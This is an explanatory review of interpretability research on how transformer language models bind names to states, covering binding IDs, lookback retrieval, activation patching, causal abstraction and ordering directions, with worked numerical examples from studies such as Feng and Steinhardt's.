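# How language models bind names to states: entity tracking, object identifiers and lookback retrieval

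## What does it mean to bind a name to a state, and how is it tested?

Binding is how a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, links a state described in the text to one person or thing and not another. Even very short texts require it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested models on a story set in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to report what one of the containers holds.

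The words in the story don't determine the answer on their own. If the coffee goes into the bottle and the beer into the cup, every word still occurs as often as before, but the right answer changes. The same problem arises with the simplest way for a neural network to represent a sentence, which is to add together the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent its words. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Cognitive scientists, who first met this difficulty in theories of the brain, call it the binding problem.

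Bob, Carla, the bottle and the cup are entities, the people and things the text names. Beer and coffee are states, which some papers call "attributes" or "values". Entity tracking is the wider task of keeping each entity's state correct throughout a text, including when it changes, as the cup's would if Carla emptied it.

Binding also differs from knowing facts. A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, while its activations are the numbers it computes afresh for each text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model needs the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, which it can store in its weights. It also needs the link between Bob and Thailand. Because that link exists only in this text, the model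 can't have learned it in training, so its activations must hold it.

### An older dispute about structure

A central dispute in cognitive science in the 1980s was whether neural networks can represent such links at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, considered a network that represents a belief as a set of active features. Features such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient" can mark each person's role, but they don't show whether Mary is loved or hated. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally therefore produces the same set as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two beliefs, but then the network would need about as many basic features as the language has sentences.

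Fodor and Pylyshyn's larger argument was about what they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A system that builds sentences out of reusable symbols has this property by default, because both sentences use the same parts, but a network has it only if its design or training produces it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits do. They argued that describing the network would then add nothing to the symbolic explanation of thought.

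Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, answered with a way to write bindings directly into vectors. The method gives one vector to each role and one to each filler, the thing that occupies the role. It binds them by multiplying every number in the filler with every number in the role (the tensor product, written ⊗), and then adds up the results for all the pairs. Made-up numbers show how this works. Let the bottle be the role (1, 0) and the cup the role (0, 1), and let beer be the filler (1, 2) and coffee (3, 1). The restaurant story becomes

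$$\text{beer}\otimes\text{bottle}+\text{coffee}\otimes\text{cup}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the drinks swaps the columns, which gives a different matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the cup's vector returns (3, 1), the vector for coffee. The recovery is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The drawback is that binding a filler of *n* numbers to a role of *m* numbers takes *n* × *m* numbers.

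Smolensky proposed this as a design. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, report that ordinary networks learn something close to it through training. They approximated the internal vectors of seven large language models with a tensor product formula and put the approximations back into the networks, whose behaviour stayed largely the same. They also edited a network's representation of a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer. When they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

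This does not quite meet the original challenge, which asked why a mind *must* be systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system that stores them as a plain list handles all four correctly, but the list doesn't explain why it contains those four and not just three of them. In the paper's experiments, a small transformer that other researchers had trained on artificial languages often failed even to behave systematically. These results provide little direct evidence about large models, but the list example still applies to them, because many different internal procedures could produce a correct answer about Carla's cup. Telling those procedures apart requires looking at what the network computes.

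### What a transformer computes

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every token position *t* the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output:

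$$\mathbf r_t^{(\ell+1)}=\mathbf r_t^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)}+\mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any link between "cup" and "coffee" has to pass through it. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so information from one layer can still be available to a much later one. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

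Each layer contains many attention heads that run in parallel. Each head uses learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to compute, from the residual stream, a query vector for the position that receives information and a key and a value vector for each position that might supply it.

$$\mathbf q_t=W_Q\,\mathbf r_t,\qquad \mathbf k_s=W_K\,\mathbf r_s,\qquad \mathbf v_s=W_V\,\mathbf r_s$$

The head compares the query at *t* with the key at *s* by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. From this it gets the attention weight

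$$\alpha_{t\to s}=\frac{\exp\!\left(\mathbf q_t^{\top}\mathbf k_s/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp\!\left(\mathbf q_t^{\top}\mathbf k_u/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights for one receiving position sum to 1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts the sum into the vector $W_O\sum_s\alpha_{t\to s}\mathbf v_s$, which goes into the residual stream at *t*. Queries and keys therefore decide where information comes from, and values decide what arrives.

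The sum in the attention weight runs only over positions *u* ≤ *t*, so a token can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left. In the restaurant story, the position of "beer" can collect information about Bob and the bottle, but the position of "Bob" can't collect information about beer, which comes later. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out in *Mixing Mechanisms* that this makes two questions about "Tim loves tea" differ. The position of "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim", which helps answer what Tim loves. The answer to who loves tea is at the position of "Tim", which has no information about tea.

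The leftward rule also means that when the question comes after the story, the activations for the story are the same whatever the question is. As Prakash and colleagues note, a model therefore benefits from storing the story's information in a form it could use later to answer many possible questions.

### Why decoding a binding is not enough

One way to look for a binding inside a model is to train a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. For example, one could collect activation vectors from thousands of restaurant stories, label each with the drink in the cup, and train a probe on them. If the probe predicts the right drink for new stories, the vectors carry information about the binding.

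A probe may read information from a model's activations that the model itself doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this weakness to training the probe separately from the model, with no role for the model's own predictions. A good score may also reflect the probe more than the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang gave probes a control task with random labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising, and subtracted the score on that task from the score on the real one. This control detects memorisation but doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so that it could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to read that property from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions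 information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

A probe can find the correct binding in a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B lists that paired six entities with six one-word tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the entities. At the end of its training, the model answered 272 of 400 trials wrongly. In 225 of those, a probe on its activations picked the correct task, while guessing would succeed about one time in six.

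A model can answer wrongly even when the information needed for the right answer reaches its output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the correct label is either 0 or 1, and the model's scores for the two are (0, −2) when the label is 0 and (0, −1) when it is 1. The first score is always higher, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever the label is 1. Yet the correct label can always be read from the second score, so the error arises only in choosing the highest score. Successful decoding therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a binding or where an error arises.

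### Interchange interventions

To find out whether a model uses an activation, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the answer. The standard way to do this is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching:

1. Run the model on an original text and record its answer.
2. Run it on a second text, the counterfactual, which differs in some chosen respect, and save the activations.
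3. Run the original again, but at a chosen token and layer replace the vector with the one saved from the counterfactual.
4. Let the model finish and compare its answer with the first one.

Replacing a vector normally changes everything computed from it, which can make the result hard to interpret. In the text about Alice and Bob, Feng and Steinhardt replace the activations at the first country and keep those at the second person and the second country at their original values. Any change in the answer then comes from the replaced activations themselves, not from their effect on the rest of the story.

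One experiment by Prakash and colleagues shows how much a well-chosen pair of texts can reveal. In the original, Bob fills the bottle with beer, Carla fills the cup with coffee, and the question concerns Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the counterfactual Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob follows with the bottle and another new drink. The question is the same, and the answer is now "tea". The patch copies one vector, the one at the colon after the word "Answer", where the model is about to reply. What the patched model says depends on what that vector carries:

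| What the copied vector carries | Predicted answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | coffee |
| The names in the question, Carla and the cup | coffee |
| The place of the answer among the drinks: the first | beer |
| The answer itself | tea |

Prakash and colleagues ran 80 such pairs through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and patched one layer at a time. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer". Beyond layer 56, the patch changed it to "tea" in all 80 pairs.

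The second result is weak evidence on its own, because so late in the computation the final vector largely determines the output, and copying it is close to copying the answer. "Beer" is much more informative because it is the wrong answer for both texts. A vector that held the word "tea" could not produce it, and neither could one that held "Carla" and "cup", since those names lead to coffee in the original. A reference to the first drink does produce it. Somewhere between layers 52 and 56, then, the model replaces the reference with the word it refers to. Prakash and colleagues call this kind of retrieval a lookback. All 80 pairs came from stories that the model answers correctly, so the experiment shows how the model gets answers right but not why it makes mistakes.

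### Matching a model against an algorithm

Each row of the table is the prediction of a small hypothetical algorithm. Causal abstraction is the formal version of this comparison. The researcher writes down an algorithm $\mathcal H$ with named variables, and an alignment, which states for each variable *A* which part *F* of the language model $\mathcal L$ is supposed to play its role. Then come matched interventions. With *o* for the original text and *c* for the counterfactual, the test is whether

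$$\mathrm{output}\big(\mathcal L_{F\leftarrow F(c)}(o)\big)=\mathrm{output}\big(\mathcal H_{A\leftarrow A(c)}(o)\big).$$

The left side of the equation is the language model's output on the original text when *F* is set to the value it takes on the counterfactual. The right side is the algorithm's output on the same text when *A* is set to its value on the counterfactual. For the restaurant story, the algorithm might number the drinks in order of mention, store the number of the drink in question as *A*, and output the drink with that number. On the counterfactual, *A* is 1. If *A* is set to 1 while the algorithm processes the original text, the algorithm outputs "beer". Patching the language model at layer 40 also makes it output "beer", so the equation holds for this pair.

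Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of input pairs for which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100 percent and an approximate one below that, with the score measuring the degree of approximation. IIA is a stricter test than ordinary accuracy. If the original and the counterfactual are always the same text, the patch changes nothing, and IIA reduces to agreement on inputs and outputs, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) observes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which the two measures differ. A small network takes two true-or-false inputs and gets all four combinations right. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, and testing each on all 16 ordered pairs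 of inputs takes 32 interventions. The outputs of the network and the algorithm differ on six of them, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 percent, which shows that the network computes the right function in a different way from the proposed algorithm.

A low score doesn't rule out the algorithm, because the researcher may have aligned its variables with the wrong parts of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) also describes a network that answers perfectly but fails the intervention test, and limits its conclusion to the alignment tested. A high score applies only to texts like those in the pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by place in the list accounts well for texts with two or three groups of entities but becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

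The right place is often smaller than a whole residual vector, which holds many kinds of information at once. Researchers therefore also patch a subspace, a chosen set of directions within the vector:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=W\mathbf h_c+(I-W)\,\mathbf h_o.$$

Here $\mathbf h_o$ is the vector from the original run and $\mathbf h_c$ is the one from the counterfactual run. The projection matrix *W* keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen directions and removes the rest, while the identity matrix *I* leaves a vector unchanged. The first term takes the chosen part from the counterfactual, and the second takes everything else from the original. For example, if $\mathbf h_o$ = (3, 1), $\mathbf h_c$ = (5, 7), and *W* keeps only the first direction, the result is (5, 1).

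To choose which directions to patch, Prakash and colleagues collected activations from 500 samples, computed the main directions along which they vary (their singular vectors), and trained a mask that keeps some of these and drops the others. Training rewards the mask when the patched model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, and penalises it for every direction it keeps. Because the mask is trained to produce this agreement, agreement on the 80 training pairs is weak evidence, so they set aside another 80 pairs for validation. In the restaurant experiment, patching only the selected directions had the same effects as patching the whole vector. The model answered "beer" when the patch was in the middle layers and "tea" when it was in the late ones.

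## Do a name and its state carry matching identifiers?

In a 2024 ICLR paper, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a language model links Bob to Thailand in its activations by putting the same mark, which they call a binding ID, on both. Each pair in a text gets its own binding ID, so Alice and France share a different one. To answer a question about Bob, the model would then retrieve the state whose binding ID matches Bob's. Later research on binding in language models builds on this proposal.

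A model could also more simply store "Bob" itself in the activations at "Thailand", which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. A binding ID is more abstract because it doesn't depend on which names and countries appear. The first pair in any text gets ID 0, the next gets ID 1, and so on.

### The hypothesis in numbers

Let *e* be an entity, *a* a state and *k* the number of their pair, counting from 0. Feng and Steinhardt write the activations at the entity as $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ and those at the state as $\Gamma_A(a,k)$. This notation makes a strong claim: apart from the word and the ID, nothing in those activations affects the answer. They then propose that the model combines the two by simple addition:

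$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

Here *f* gives the vector for the word and *b* the vector for the ID. The entity and its state can have different ID vectors, which match only in that the model treats them as belonging together.

Some invented numbers show what the equations predict. Let France be (5, 1) and Thailand (2, 4), and let the ID vectors for states be $b_A(0)$ = (1, 0) and $b_A(1)$ = (0, 2). In the text about Alice and Bob, France comes first and Thailand second, so their activations are

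$$\Gamma_A(\text{France},0)=(6,1),\qquad \Gamma_A(\text{Thailand},1)=(2,6).$$

The difference between the two IDs, which Feng and Steinhardt write as $\Delta_A(1)$, is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). Adding it to France's vector gives (5, 3), which is France with ID 1. Subtracting it from Thailand's vector gives (3, 4), which is Thailand with ID 0. The two countries have now exchanged IDs. Alice still has ID 0, so the model should now output Bangkok as the city where she lives.

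In a real model, nobody knows the vectors *f* and *b* separately. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging activations over many texts and subtracting the average at the first country from the average at the second. The same countries appear in both positions, so their contributions cancel. With the invented numbers, the average is (3.5, 4.5) in second position and (4.5, 2.5) in first, and the difference is again (−1, 2). This procedure can only recover differences between IDs, because adding the same vector to every ID and subtracting it from every word's vector would leave all the activations unchanged.

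### Replacing one activation at a time

Feng and Steinhardt did most of their tests on a task they call CAPITALS, which uses texts like the one about Alice and Bob. Every name and country is a single token, and the answer is the capital city. Unless noted below, the model is LLaMA-30b, from Meta's first LLaMA family.

If the hypothesis is right, replacing the activations at one country with those at a country from another text should change only that state. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. For example, a second text might say that Carol lives in the capital of Japan and Dan in the capital of Egypt. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on many pairs of texts like these, with two people in each text, and copied activations at all layers from the second text into the first.

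The results fit the prediction. In the example, replacing France with Japan makes Tokyo the likely answer for Alice and leaves Bangkok as the answer for Bob. Replacing Alice with Carol as well makes Tokyo the answer for Carol. When asked about Alice, the model then gives all the cities roughly equal probability, as expected if her activations held her only link to a state. The experiments treat a name and the token just after it as one position because the binding information for the name was found at both.

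The activations at "Japan" come from a text that doesn't mention Alice, yet the model links them to her. The simplest explanation is that they carry an identifier that the first name-state pair has in both texts.

### Moving activations to new positions

A model might also pair names with countries by comparing their positions in the text. If it relied on binding IDs instead, moving the activations to other positions should not change the pairings. Feng and Steinhardt call this property position independence.

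They could test this because of the way LLaMA models encode position. In these models, and in the Pythia family that Feng and Steinhardt also studied, attention uses rotary position embeddings. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and then compares them:

$$\mathbf q_m^{\top}\mathbf k_n=(R_m W_Q\,\mathbf r_m)^{\top}(R_n W_K\,\mathbf r_n).$$

$R_m$ and $R_n$ are the rotations for positions *m* and *n*. Each layer applies them again, and they never become part of the residual stream. Feng and Steinhardt could therefore replace $R_n$ with the rotation for another position, which made later tokens attend to the activations from position *n* as if they were at that other position, without changing the activations themselves.

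They moved the two names step by step until the names had swapped places, then did the same with the two countries. Swapping the names changed almost nothing, though it would have reversed the answers if position alone determined the binding. Swapping the countries had a small effect that grew gradually with the distance moved. A country became a more likely answer as it moved later in the text.

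Feng and Steinhardt regard this effect as a bias rather than part of the binding, because it favours the later country whichever person the question is about. Rotary embeddings may cause the bias, because they tend to weaken attention to distant tokens and the later country is closer to the question.

To correct for the bias, they use a calibrated accuracy. For each place in the text, they take the median log probability of the answer from that place over all questions, and subtract it before choosing the highest score. For example, suppose the log probabilities of Paris and Bangkok are −2 and −1 when the question is about Alice, and −3 and −0.5 when it is about Bob. Bangkok scores higher both times. Subtracting the medians, −2.5 for Paris and −0.75 for Bangkok, gives Paris the higher score for Alice and Bangkok the higher score for Bob. All the accuracies below are calibrated this way. They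 measure whether the model's scores reflect the binding, and the model's actual answers may be right less often.

### Exchanging the identifiers

Copying whole activations changes the word and any ID together. To change the ID alone, Feng and Steinhardt used what they call mean interventions, which add and subtract the average difference between two IDs, as in the example with France and Thailand. They estimated the differences from 500 samples and then exchanged the IDs of the two countries, of the two names, or of both. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text:

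| Question about | No change | Countries' IDs exchanged | Names' IDs exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| The second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The measure compares only the two capitals that could be right, so a model with no information about who lives where would score about 0.5. Scores between 0.00 and 0.03 mean that the model almost always ranked the other person's city higher. Exchanging the IDs on both sides restores the original answers even though it alters more activations than exchanging them on one side, so damage to the activations can't explain this pattern. Matching can explain it, because Alice and France have the same ID again when both sides change. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, with accuracy staying between 0.97 and 1.00.

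The result also supports the idea that the model adds the ID to the word. If the model instead used Smolensky's tensor products, the change needed to turn one ID into another would depend on the country, so a single average vector would work only to the extent that the countries' vectors are similar.

### How far apart identifiers must be

Feng and Steinhardt investigated whether IDs work like separate symbols or vary continuously, using the smaller LLaMA-13b. They took texts with two name-state pairs and subtracted the difference between the pairs' IDs, which gave both pairs the same ID and reduced accuracy to chance. Then they added a new vector to each pair and checked whether the model could tell the pairs apart again. Each new vector was a sum of multiples of two differences, between IDs 0 and 1 and between IDs 0 and 2.

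Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two new IDs were close together and was consistently high when they were far apart. This held even for negative multiples and for points well outside the area between the three original IDs. Valid IDs therefore seem to fill a continuous region of the activation space, where the distance between two IDs determines how well the model can distinguish them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) later drew on this idea to read whole statements out of a model's activations in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*.

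Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain attention heads compare the IDs, and a short calculation shows why this would make distance important. Suppose a question about entity *i* produces a query that contains its ID, and the key at state *j* contains the state's ID. If the matrix *M* combines the head's query and key matrices, the IDs contribute the score

$$S_{ij}=b_E(i)^{\top}M\,b_A(j).$$

To answer both questions correctly, the head needs $S_{00}>S_{01}$ and $S_{11}>S_{10}$. Adding the two conditions gives

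$$S_{00}+S_{11}-S_{01}-S_{10}=\big[b_E(1)-b_E(0)\big]^{\top}M\,\big[b_A(1)-b_A(0)\big]>0.$$

The middle expression depends only on the differences between the IDs and shrinks towards zero as the IDs get closer together. Reversing the sign of both differences leaves it unchanged, which would explain why negative multiples also work. The experiment compared only two IDs at a time, so it doesn't show how many a model can distinguish.

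### Larger models and other texts

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the mean interventions on Pythia and LLaMA models of several sizes, but with three pairs in each text. Three pairs allow a more specific prediction, because there is more than one wrong answer. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol live in the capitals of France, Thailand and Japan. If each name takes the ID of the next one, Alice gets Bob's ID, 1, and the model should place her in Bangkok. If each country takes the ID of the next one, Japan gets France's ID, 0, and the model should place Alice in Tokyo.

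The larger the model, the more reliably its answers changed as predicted. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of both families. They take this as evidence against the common view that larger models are always harder to interpret, since only the larger ones had this simple structure. The finding applies to two families of models from 2023, but *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that models which process both images and text bind an object's features through a similar index, based on the object's position in the picture.

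The IDs also transfer between tasks. For this test, Feng and Steinhardt removed the IDs from CAPITALS texts with three pairs, which brought accuracy down to about chance, or 0.33. They then added ID differences that they had measured in a different task:

| Source of the ID differences | Form of the text | Accuracy on CAPITALS |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
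| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| BIOS | A name, followed by a short biography | 0.47 |
| Random directions | – | 0.31 |
| No vectors added | – | 0.30 |

The fairest comparison is with the first row, which uses the task's own IDs. IDs from PARALLEL do almost as well, although that task lists all the names before any of the countries, so the model can't be creating IDs just by marking words that share a clause. In SHAPES, the entities are colours and the states are shapes, so an entity doesn't have to be a noun. The weak result for BIOS may come from the method, which tests only a single token for the ID, while the states in BIOS are about a sentence long.

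If the model uses these IDs to bind names to states, changing them should also affect the conclusions it draws from the text. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-65b with a longer problem. The text gives the country where Elizabeth lives, and the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan, along with similar facts about other cities. The model must then name the colour Elizabeth likes. Without intervention, accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Swapping the IDs on one side reduced it to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping them on both sides restored it to 0.71 and 0.77. The low scores are roughly what one would expect if the model swapped the two people's answers and otherwise made about as many mistakes as before.

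Binding can also involve three terms, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts". Feng and Steinhardt kept one term constant (for example, both people might come from Italy), asked about another and had the model supply the third. They tried all six ways of assigning name, country and hobby to these roles. Exchanging the IDs on one side reduced accuracy to between 0.00 and 0.03, and exchanging them on both sides restored it to at least 0.99.

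Because one term is always constant, each of these texts still contains only two pairs to tell apart. Many real texts state several facts about each person, such as where Sean comes from and where he lives now. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts of this kind and found a grid in the middle layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, with one direction for the person and the other for the kind of fact. When they moved a state's activations across the grid, the state scored highest as an answer in the cell for its own person and kind of fact. A single number for each pair may therefore be enough only when each entity has one state.

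### Do the two properties prove the mechanism?

Feng and Steinhardt also offer an informal argument that only binding IDs could produce both factorizability and position independence. In the case of two pairs, it runs as follows:

1. Take the activations at "Bob" from any text in which Bob is the first person, and call them $\Gamma_E(\text{Bob},0)$. Take $\Gamma_E(\text{Alice},1)$ from a text in which Alice is the second.
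2. Put these into a text where France comes first and Thailand second. By factorizability, the model links Bob to France and Alice to Thailand.
3. Exchange the positions of the two names. By position independence, the links don't change.

The order is now Alice, France, Bob, Thailand, but the model still places Alice in Bangkok. Position can't explain this, so the explanation must lie in the activations. Alice's activations and Thailand's both come from second place. In general, the model links names and states that have the same *k*, which is how Feng and Steinhardt define the mechanism.

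The steps are sound if both properties hold exactly, but the conclusion is weaker than it may appear. In this argument, *k* only labels where the activations came from, so any lasting record of that place would fit, including a record that a name is the second one in the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, point out that a binding ID and an item's order of mention are interchangeable when each entity has exactly one state. Moving activations to new positions doesn't distinguish the two, because a record of order inside the activations would move with them.

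The argument also doesn't show that the model adds the ID to the word, because a model that multiplied the two could pass both tests. The evidence for addition comes from the mean interventions.

The two properties also don't rule out a second mechanism that works alongside the IDs. The activations at each country might also contain a copy of the person's name. If so, when Feng and Steinhardt copy the activations at Japan into the text about Alice and Bob, they would also copy the name "Carol". No country's activations would then contain Alice's name, so the IDs alone would decide the answer to a question about her, and the test would succeed even though the model also stores names.

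The mean interventions are more informative here because averaging over many texts removes the individual names. After the exchange, France would still carry the name "Alice" but have Bob's ID, so the two mechanisms would give different answers. The model almost always followed the ID, which shows that the ID dominates when there are two pairs. It may not dominate in longer texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also retrieve states by the word in the question, which helps in the middle of longer lists.

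### A task without binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt found one task in which the model binds directly, a multiple-choice question about whether a film review is positive or negative. The text lists the options first, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", then gives the review, and the model must answer with a letter. Because the options come first, the model has to store the link between letter and option before it reads the review. LLaMA-30b couldn't handle this unusual format, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13b, which had further training in following instructions.

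They prepared a second text with the letters exchanged, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", and copied activations from the ends of its lines into the first text. Copying just the activations for the last part of each option word and the white space after it switched nearly all the answers to the new letters. Those tokens are the same in both texts, and "Negative" is the first option in both. If the activations held only the option and a binding ID, copying them would have changed nothing, so they must also contain information about the letter.

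It isn't clear why this task is different. Word order doesn't fully explain the difference. In "C: Negative", the answer comes before the word that the model has to find, so the position of "Negative" can store the answer. In CAPITALS, the name comes before the country, so the name's position can't store the country. But SHAPES also puts the answer first, as in "The square is green", and its IDs still worked when Feng and Steinhardt transferred them to CAPITALS. The multiple-choice test also used a different model with different training, so either the task or the model could be responsible.

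Multiple-choice questions don't always lead to direct binding. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B in the usual format, where the question comes before the options. They trained probes to predict the model's choice. Right after the last option, the probes could predict the position of the chosen option but not its letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, near the place where the model gives its answer. When the letters were reassigned at random, the early probes still identified the chosen option but no longer its letter. This suggests that the model first selects a position in the list and then looks up the letter. Storing every pairing in advance is less useful when the question is already known, so this result is compatible with direct binding when the options come first.

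### How a model makes and reads the identifiers

These experiments don't show how a model creates binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt held the later names and countries fixed, which removed any effect of one pair on the next pair's ID. They also copied all layers together, so the results don't show which layer writes the ID. The model must somehow detect that a new pair has begun and give both of its members the same ID, even when a list of other names separates them.

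In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied how attention reads the IDs, which Feng and Steinhardt could only guess at. They examined nine attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using texts that listed nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question about which box held one of them. They found two parts of the query and key vectors that make a head attend to the right box. One part has two or three dimensions and represents the object's place in the list, while the other has nine or ten and represents the object itself. Exchanging one of these parts between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Heads therefore do compare a marker of place, but they use it together with the word. The experiment measured the effect on attention but not on the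 model's answers.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, applied mean interventions directly to queries and keys. In their texts, two of three boxes swap contents, and the model is then asked about one box. In each of four models, they chose a group of attention heads that helps direct attention to the answer, then shifted the IDs in the queries, in the keys or in both. If the heads match IDs, either shift alone should move attention to the other pair, and the two shifts together should cancel out.

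Gemma-2-9B behaved in this way. Shifting the queries typically multiplied the ratio of attention on the other pair to attention on the original pair by about 14. Shifting the keys multiplied it by about 8, and shifting both left it nearly unchanged. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, but very weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the keys roughly tripled this ratio, while shifting the queries had little effect and did not cancel the effect of shifting the keys. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B also depended mainly on the keys. The Llama models may still match IDs in some other form, since Oh and Demberg note that their averages could miss binding information that is nonlinear or spread over several subspaces.

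## Does the identifier record order of mention?

In 2024, Dai and colleagues argued that models record the order of mention, in what they called an ordering ID. If they are right, the binding ID that Bob shares with Thailand marks Bob as the second person in the text and Thailand as the second country. Otherwise, it might be an arbitrary tag that only has to differ from the one on Alice and France.

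### A direction for order

The experiments mainly use Llama-2-7B and lists of seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". After each list, the model has to complete the sentence "Box Z contains the". Five more sets of texts replace the boxes with people who sell, apply, move, bring or push things.

From 1,000 texts, they took the residual stream vector at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they appeared in the list, whatever their letters. In much earlier and much later layers, boxes from different places in the list overlapped. Llama-3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B showed a similar pattern.

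These vectors come from the final sentence, where the model could already have looked up Box Z's position in the list. They show that the model retrieves this position, but not how it marked the box in the list itself.

### Moving a box along the direction

To find out whether the model uses this information, Dai and colleagues edited the vector for the first box:

$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h+\alpha B^{\top}(B\mathbf h+\beta\,\mathbf v).$$

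The matrix *B* reads off the vector's coordinates in the subspace, and $B^{\top}$ turns coordinates back into a full vector. One step along the order direction is **v**, β is the number of steps, and α sets the strength of the edit. In Llama-2-7B the step was 2.5 and α was 3, so each step moved the vector by 7.5 units. One step should make the model answer with the second state, two steps with the third, and so on. One of their examples gave this result:

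| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted answer | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The paper prints 18 such examples, three for each kind of text. The model gave the predicted answer after 88 of the 108 edits in these examples. Edits of one, two or six steps always worked, while edits of three or four steps worked 26 times out of 36, and edits of five steps only 8 times out of 18. Eighteen examples are too few for a reliable rate, but the larger tests show the same trend. Each state's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place, and after three steps the fourth state was the most common answer.

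Dai and colleagues attribute the misses to how the places in the list are laid out along the direction. Each place covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next range or jump over it. The misses at five steps fit this explanation, because nine of the ten went too far and produced the last state. Six steps can't overshoot, which may be why they always worked.

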